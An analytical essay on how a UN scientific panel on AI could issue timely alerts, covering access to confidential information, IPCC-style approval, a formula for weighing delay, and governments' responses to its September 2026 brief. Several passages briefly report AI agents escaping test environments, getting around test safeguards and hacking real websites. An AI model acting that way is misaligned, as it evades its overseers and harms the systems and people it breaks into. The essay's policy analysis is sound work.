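The next group is outside evaluators who work under an agreement with a developer. The terms of that agreement determine whether they can pass on what they learn. For some time before 26 August, METR's and Redwood's investigators presumably knew a good deal that the Panel's members didn't.

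National institutes such as Britain's AISI also learn of dangers early, because they run their own tests. The Panel sees whatever they publish when everyone else does, but sharing results privately is harder. An institute that tests a company's unreleased model has probably promised to keep the results confidential. It may also worry about security, since the Panel's members come from the United States, China, Russia and Iran, among other countries. They serve in a personal capacity, but a government institute would still hesitate to send all 40 of them details of an unfixed software flaw.

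Regulators are the only outsiders who can compel a company to hand over information. The EU's AI Office can demand documents, and developers of the most advanced models must report serious incidents to it. But the AI Act also requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, and it does not provide a way to pass such material to a UN panel. The Office could choose to share a general summary.

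People who serve on several bodies don't solve this problem. If Yoshua Bengio learned of a danger from confidential files as a member of the EU's scientific panel, he couldn't tell his 39 colleagues at the UN. He might even have to avoid suggesting a brief on the subject, because the suggestion could reveal what he knew. Members who work for AI companies face similar limits on sharing their employers' secrets.

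### The evidence dilemma

The Panel's preliminary report describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments can make important decisions about AI now, without enough scientific support, or wait for the evidence. But research moves more slowly than AI development, so "by the time the evidence exists, it might be too late" to make those decisions.

UNRIC's *AI explained*, a public guide from a UN information centre, describes a slightly different problem, in which the technology may have moved on by the time there is enough evidence. A newer study can correct findings that are outdated in this way. The problem the Panel describes is more serious because by then harm may already have happened, or a technology may have spread too widely for governments to control.

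The dilemma the members described for governments also applies to assessment panels like theirs. A panel that waits for solid studies will give most of its warnings late, and one that doesn't has to rely on a few incidents and on what companies say about them.

The dilemma also covers two problems that need different solutions. Sometimes the evidence doesn't exist yet, and more research would help. For example, the members wrote that research does not allow a clear conclusion about AI's effects on jobs. No company is withholding the answer. In other cases, as with the wiki and the Medicare portal, the evidence exists but outsiders can't see it, and solving that problem requires disclosure.

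The members call the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and list several responses. Researchers can test AI systems in realistic environments instead of with quiz questions, and they can look inside a model for signs of dishonesty. Developers can monitor how a system behaves after release and report incidents. These would all help, but looking inside models and monitoring them after release depend heavily on the companies. Outsiders can examine the inner workings of a closed model only if its developer gives them access, and developers have no common standard for sharing data about how people use their systems. If anyone can download a model, even its developer can't see what users do with it.

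### Time, money and scope

Members would need time to watch for new dangers, and they have little to spare. In the months before the preliminary report, they held a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online meetings on top of their other jobs. The secretariat staff listed in the report include people for fundraising, logistics, communications, editing and note-taking, but nobody whose job is to monitor incidents or test AI systems. Three people from the United Nations University helped with drafting and editing, and they took instructions on content from the Panel.

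The Panel's funding is uncertain. When Guterres announced the candidates in February, a journalist asked him how a UN that expected to run out of cash in July could support the Panel. Guterres said he had "no doubt" that funding could be found for a purpose of global interest, according to the UN's transcript. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private foundation, then contributed money or services. The secretariat acknowledged that the Panel could not have done its work without its donors. A monitoring team would need steadier funding, because dangers may appear in a year when donors have lost interest.

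Donations also raise questions about the Panel's independence. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assesses. The Panel strongly criticized OpenAI's security in its first brief, which is some evidence that those ties did not soften the brief. A warning about one company would still look less credible if readers thought the Panel's supporters had invested in a competitor.

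The ban on military subjects probably also keeps information from the Panel. Armed forces and intelligence agencies are likely to be among the first to learn what AI can do in a cyberattack. They have good reasons to keep that knowledge secret and little reason to share it with a panel that is not allowed to study military uses of AI.

### Informal knowledge and the September invitation

Defenders of the Panel can reply that its members also learn things outside official channels. Members have former students and colleagues at many AI companies, and they hear about unusual results at conferences or over dinner. The mandate lets them consult such people informally, without permission from governments.

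Informal contacts are a good way for a panel to detect a danger. Members can learn from a rumour which questions to ask, perhaps weeks before a company publishes anything. But they can't cite it as evidence, and an employee who talks may lose their job. Members who live near the leading laboratories will also hear more than the others, and several members may be relying on the same friend at a company.

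If the Panel heard a rumour of a danger, it could send the company specific questions and publish the reply, or report that none came. Its mandate does not appear to forbid this. If the company refused to answer, governments would know that the facts were missing because the company had withheld them, though the refusal would not prove that the danger was real.

When the Panel published its September brief, Guterres encouraged experts "from frontier AI labs and AI safety institutes, to engage" with its work, but this did not oblige them to share anything. No formal arrangement between the Panel and a laboratory or testing institute appears to have followed by the end of November. Guterres also drew attention to a call for governments to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. Such a body might obtain the information the Panel lacks, but governments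 have not created it.

Companies have voluntarily become more open. In September OpenAI disclosed six more cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour and announced a new system for publishing such incidents, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*. Two other laboratories also made disclosures after the Hugging Face incident, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*. The Panel benefits because these disclosures are public. But each company still decides what counts as an incident and when to publish it, and could stop if disclosure became too embarrassing or expensive.

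A formal agreement could itself delay warnings. Companies would probably share private information only in return for confidentiality, and members who accepted that condition might know about a danger for months without being free to warn anyone. Security researchers have a partial solution. Many report a software flaw to the company responsible and publish it after a fixed period, often 90 days, whether or not the company has fixed it. An agreement with the Panel could set a much shorter limit, perhaps two weeks, after which members could describe the danger in general terms, without the details that would help an attacker.

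## Whether governments would heed an alert they had not approved

Defenders of line-by-line approval argue that governments are more likely to act on a text their delegates have agreed to, because a government can't easily disown wording it negotiated. If the defenders are right, the procedure that lets the AI Panel's members work quickly also reduces their influence.

The climate record only partly supports the argument. Governments have made good use of approved findings when they already wanted to act, but several have disowned findings they had approved when they did not want to act.

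### The 1.5°C report and national targets

The IPCC's 2018 report found that to hold warming to 1.5°C, the world would have to cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030. Emissions would have to reach net zero around 2050, with people removing as much carbon dioxide from the air as they add.

A week after the summary came out, the British government asked its official climate advisers whether to tighten the national target, then an 80% cut in greenhouse gases by 2050. They recommended net zero in May 2019, and Parliament made it law that June. In 2021 nearly 200 governments repeated the 45% figure and the mid-century date in their joint decision at the Glasgow climate conference.

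Approval probably helped in Glasgow, because diplomats could copy figures that IPCC members had already accepted instead of negotiating new ones. Its effect in Britain is less clear, because the advisers could read the chapters and judge the evidence for themselves. Sweden had passed a net-zero law in 2017, before the report existed. Governments also find it easier to accept a figure than to meet it, and the world emitted more carbon dioxide from fossil fuels in 2024 than in 2018.

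### Governments that approved the summary and rejected the report

The test came nine weeks after the approval session, at the December 2018 climate conference in Katowice, Poland (COP24). Most countries wanted the conference to "welcome" the 1.5°C report, but the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait would agree only to "note" it. Because the conference works by consensus, the four countries' objections blocked the wording. A week later, delegates agreed to welcome the report's "timely completion" and invite countries to use it.

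All four governments belonged to the IPCC, which had approved the summary by consensus. The American delegation had said at the time that accepting the report did not mean endorsing its findings, and it gave the same reason in Katowice. A government can therefore take part in approving a summary line by line without endorsing its findings or committing to act on them.

In January 2026 the United States went further and announced it was leaving the IPCC and IPBES, along with dozens of other international organisations. American delegates had helped approve IPCC summaries for more than three decades, but one administration's consent did not bind a later one. This matters less for an alert, which has to work within weeks.

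Approval helps governments that are willing to act, because it gives them agreed figures and protects them from the charge of relying on activists, but it has not made unwilling governments act.

### What followed the pandemic report

One comparison is the IPBES report on pandemics, which came out in October 2020 with a notice that governments had not approved it. The report proposed a high-level council of governments to prevent pandemics, but governments have not created one.

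Several later decisions resemble the report's advice, but none can be confidently credited to it, because many scientists and health bodies were making similar proposals in 2020. Two weeks after the launch, WHO and its partners announced plans for an expert panel on diseases that pass between animals and people, but France and Germany had pressed for that panel. The global biodiversity agreement of 2022 asks countries to reduce the risk of such diseases spreading from wildlife, and the WHO pandemic agreement of 2025 has provisions on prevention.

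The workshop's clearest effect was within IPBES. It was meant to help plan a larger assessment, and member governments approved the summary of that assessment in December 2024.

This is a disappointing record for a quick report, but it doesn't show that government approval would have changed it. In late 2020 governments were busy with hospitals and vaccines, and it would have been hard to get their attention for advice about forests and the wildlife trade whether or not they had approved it.

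### How much delay approval is worth

Suppose approval does make governments more likely to act. It also takes time, and a late warning prevents less harm. Let $q_0$ be the probability that governments act on an unapproved alert and $q_1$ the probability that they act on an approved one. Approval takes $w$ weeks, and the harm that a warning could prevent halves every $h$ weeks. Approval is then worth the wait only if

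$$\frac{q_1}{q_0} > 2^{w/h}.$$

The IPCC gives governments at least eight weeks to review a draft summary. The value of a warning about a jump in AI capability might halve every four weeks. An eight-week wait would then cut that value to a quarter, so waiting would be worthwhile only if approval made governments more than four times as likely to act. That would be impossible if they already acted on unapproved alerts at least a quarter of the time. For a slow trend, where the value of a warning might halve every two years, approval would only have to make governments about 5% more likely to act.

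The halving times are guesses, but the difference between the two results is large enough that it would remain even if they were considerably wrong. Approval can easily be worth the delay for a report on climate or on long-term trends in AI. It is not worth the delay for an alert unless governments would almost always ignore the unapproved version.

### The AI Panel's standing with governments

The AI Panel starts with broad support, but the United States opposes it. The General Assembly appointed the Panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The American delegate called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. This opposition matters because most of the leading AI companies are American, so the US government is the one best placed to act on many alerts.

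Requiring governments to approve an alert would not ensure that they heeded it. If the panel adopted the IPCC's consensus rule, a hostile government could hold up the alert, and if it lost the argument it could leave the panel. Countries without a frontier AI industry might feel more committed to a text they had negotiated, but they have less power over the companies that develop frontier AI.

Tony Oweke explains in an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations why the Panel has so few ties to governments. Developing countries wanted a loose link through which states could give it administrative and governance guidance, but richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Oweke warns that complete isolation can make scientific findings irrelevant to policymakers. He thinks the Panel can earn political legitimacy by being open about its procedures, showing that it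 is independent, and including diverse perspectives in its reports.

The Panel may struggle to show that it is independent. Governments wanted to protect it from large technology companies even more than from one another, yet four of its 40 members have their main jobs at such companies in the United States. Oweke also notes that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. Alerts would have to be briefs, so a government that wanted to ignore one could cite the lighter scrutiny.

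Other critics doubt that the Panel's work can be purely scientific. *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* (McNeil, 2026) argues that many of the Panel's questions are "fundamentally political", such as how states should attract investment or build computing capacity. What counts as a risk or an opportunity depends on what people think AI is for.

This is a fair objection to parts of the preliminary report, where the members discuss who should benefit from AI and how. It is a weaker objection to a statement that agents escaped from a test, because the truth of that statement doesn't depend on the reader's politics. But somebody has to choose which facts deserve an alert. If the members warned about escaping agents but never about automated decisions that wrongly cut off people's welfare payments, their choices would reflect a judgement about whose losses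 matter most.

When the General Assembly created the Panel, Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) called the UN's new arrangements "mostly powerless" but capable of setting important agendas. The September brief was the first test of whether an alert-like text from the Panel could set an agenda.

### The week of the brief

The brief came out on Monday 21 September, and a good deal happened in the following days. Most of it was already under way.

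In a statement the same day, Guterres welcomed both the brief and a declaration by world leaders, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). His support was unsurprising because he has long argued for global rules on AI.

The declaration is a better test. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists 22 leaders, who represent 20 countries and the European Commission, though news reports described it as the work of 22 countries. The leaders asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that would "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

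The text refers to AI systems that had recently got around test safeguards and broken into real systems, but it doesn't mention the Panel or its brief. Collecting 22 leaders' signatures takes longer than a morning, so the leaders must have agreed most of the text beforehand. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, said that the initiative responded to concerns raised by people at AI companies, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* reports that the organisers also cited the Hugging Face attack. The organisers may have seen a draft of the brief, but there is no public sign that they did.

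Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories, and that the call is not binding and sets no thresholds. By November, 32 states and the Commission had signed, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

On 23 September Bengio addressed the UN Security Council. France had planned a meeting on AI at least a week before the brief, since Tiền Phong's *Hội đồng Bảo an Liên Hợp Quốc sắp họp về AI* reported in mid-September that one was coming. Bengio was the first of four speakers, ahead of the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic and a co-founder of Hugging Face, according to The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026). The meeting gave the Panel an audience with the Council's 15 member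 governments two days after its brief had suggested that AI safety might be becoming a matter of collective security.

Bengio went beyond the brief. He told the Council that "the dangers are real and imminent," according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. The Panel, by contrast, had declined to say when a severe loss of control might happen. Bengio also called for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). He wanted governments to license the most advanced AI as well (Stanciuc, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, 2026).

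The Panel is not allowed to recommend policy, but a co-chair can do so in his own name. Delegates who heard him can hardly have separated his views from the Panel's. This probably made the warning more vivid to governments inclined to listen and easier for others to dismiss as advocacy.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, told the Council that "you cannot govern technology you do not understand" and that bodies like the Council should help countries share good practice and build their own expertise, according to The Business Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, was more open to an alarm and called for emergency response mechanisms, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

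Washington objected more to the UN's role than to warnings in general. Before a meeting of their presidents that week, American and Chinese officials had discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings*. Both governments evidently saw a use for quick warnings through a channel they controlled.

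### From New York to Bridgetown

Two months later Guterres and Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, hosted a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy whose office supports the Panel, explained the summit's origins to Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*. He pointed first to the incidents in which AI models had hacked into websites, and then to growing interest among governments, 135 of which had mentioned AI in their General Assembly speeches in September, up from about 50 a year earlier.

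In his address on 23 November, Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The hosts' closing call asked governments only to "begin discussions", dpa-AFX reports. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* describes that call as a political appeal with no firm funding and no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to keep pressing governments.

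The framework would include independent tests of advanced models and reports of serious incidents across borders. If governments keep to his schedule, they will finish it about 16 months after the agents broke into Hugging Face.

The table compares the four responses.

| Response | Date in 2026 | Planned before the brief? | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guterres's statement | 21 September | no | the brief and the leaders' call |
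| Leaders' call | 21 September | yes | recent breaches and warnings from AI companies |
| Security Council meeting | 23 September | yes | the danger to security if people lose control of AI |
| Bridgetown summit | 23 November | not known | AI models hacking into websites |

Only Guterres's statement clearly depended on the brief. The incident, the companies' own warnings and the General Assembly's schedule explain most of the other responses. Guterres had already told reporters five days before the brief that AI would be "a major topic" in his talks with world leaders, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI* (2026).

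The brief may still have helped in ways that are hard to trace. A diplomat from a country without AI laboratories could cite a UN panel instead of OpenAI's account of its own mistake. But no government is publicly known to have tested a system, changed a rule or questioned a company because of the brief.

The responses were also slow by the standards of an alert. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, objected that negotiating a worldwide agreement takes years, during which companies can carry on as before. He wanted the EU and the United States to enforce their existing laws, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. If governments can respond only with a new round of diplomacy, issuing even a good alert in eight days rather than 62 would make little difference.

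### A recipient, a duty and a plan

For governments to use an alert, a specific person or office must receive it and be obliged to respond, and the possible responses must be known beforehand. The EU's qualified alert comes close to meeting these conditions, since the AI Office must either act on it or close it and already has legal powers. The AI Panel has no comparable arrangement.

No body is responsible for acting on the reports of the UN's scientific panel on AI. The panel presents them each year to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which makes no binding decisions. The co-chairs of each Dialogue write a summary, which carries less political weight because governments don't negotiate it, according to Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance*. A former senior OECD official complained in IPS Journal that after a Security Council meeting on AI, it was still unclear who would be in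 charge if something went wrong with the technology.

An alert about a cyber danger would naturally go to the national teams that respond to computer attacks, which could pass it to hospitals, banks and power companies within hours. But rich countries have 500 such teams and low-income countries only six, according to figures that Gill cited before the Bridgetown summit. Even if the Panel sent its alert to every capital on the same day, many would have nobody who could use it.

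No government or company has a duty to respond to an alert from the Panel. States could accept a light duty by promising to publish, within two weeks of an alert, what they had done about it or why they had done nothing. A government that thought the warning was wrong could say so, but others would notice if it ignored the alert.

Agreed actions are the hardest part, and the Panel's mandate forbids it to prescribe any. Governments could agree on them in advance. They might decide, for example, that if the Panel reports agents escaping from tests at two or more companies, national regulators will ask every developer to prove that its test systems are isolated. The Panel's members would then only have to report the escapes, without prescribing a response. In Bridgetown, Mottley suggested another such measure, a contractual right to switch off any AI system that her government buys.

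A plan of this kind would keep much of the value of government approval. Delegates would debate the response before an emergency, and the alert itself would not need their consent. They would also need a rule to stop one state from blocking the plan. The IPS Journal essay cites the OECD's convention against bribery, under which members approve reports on individual countries by "consensus minus one", so that a single objector can't prevent agreement.

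The United States would probably refuse a plan run by the UN. It might accept one in which each country chose its own response, since Kratsios asked for national expertise and shared good practice. The institution called for in September could receive alerts and would convene states when agreed thresholds were reached, but governments have not yet agreed on the institution or the thresholds.
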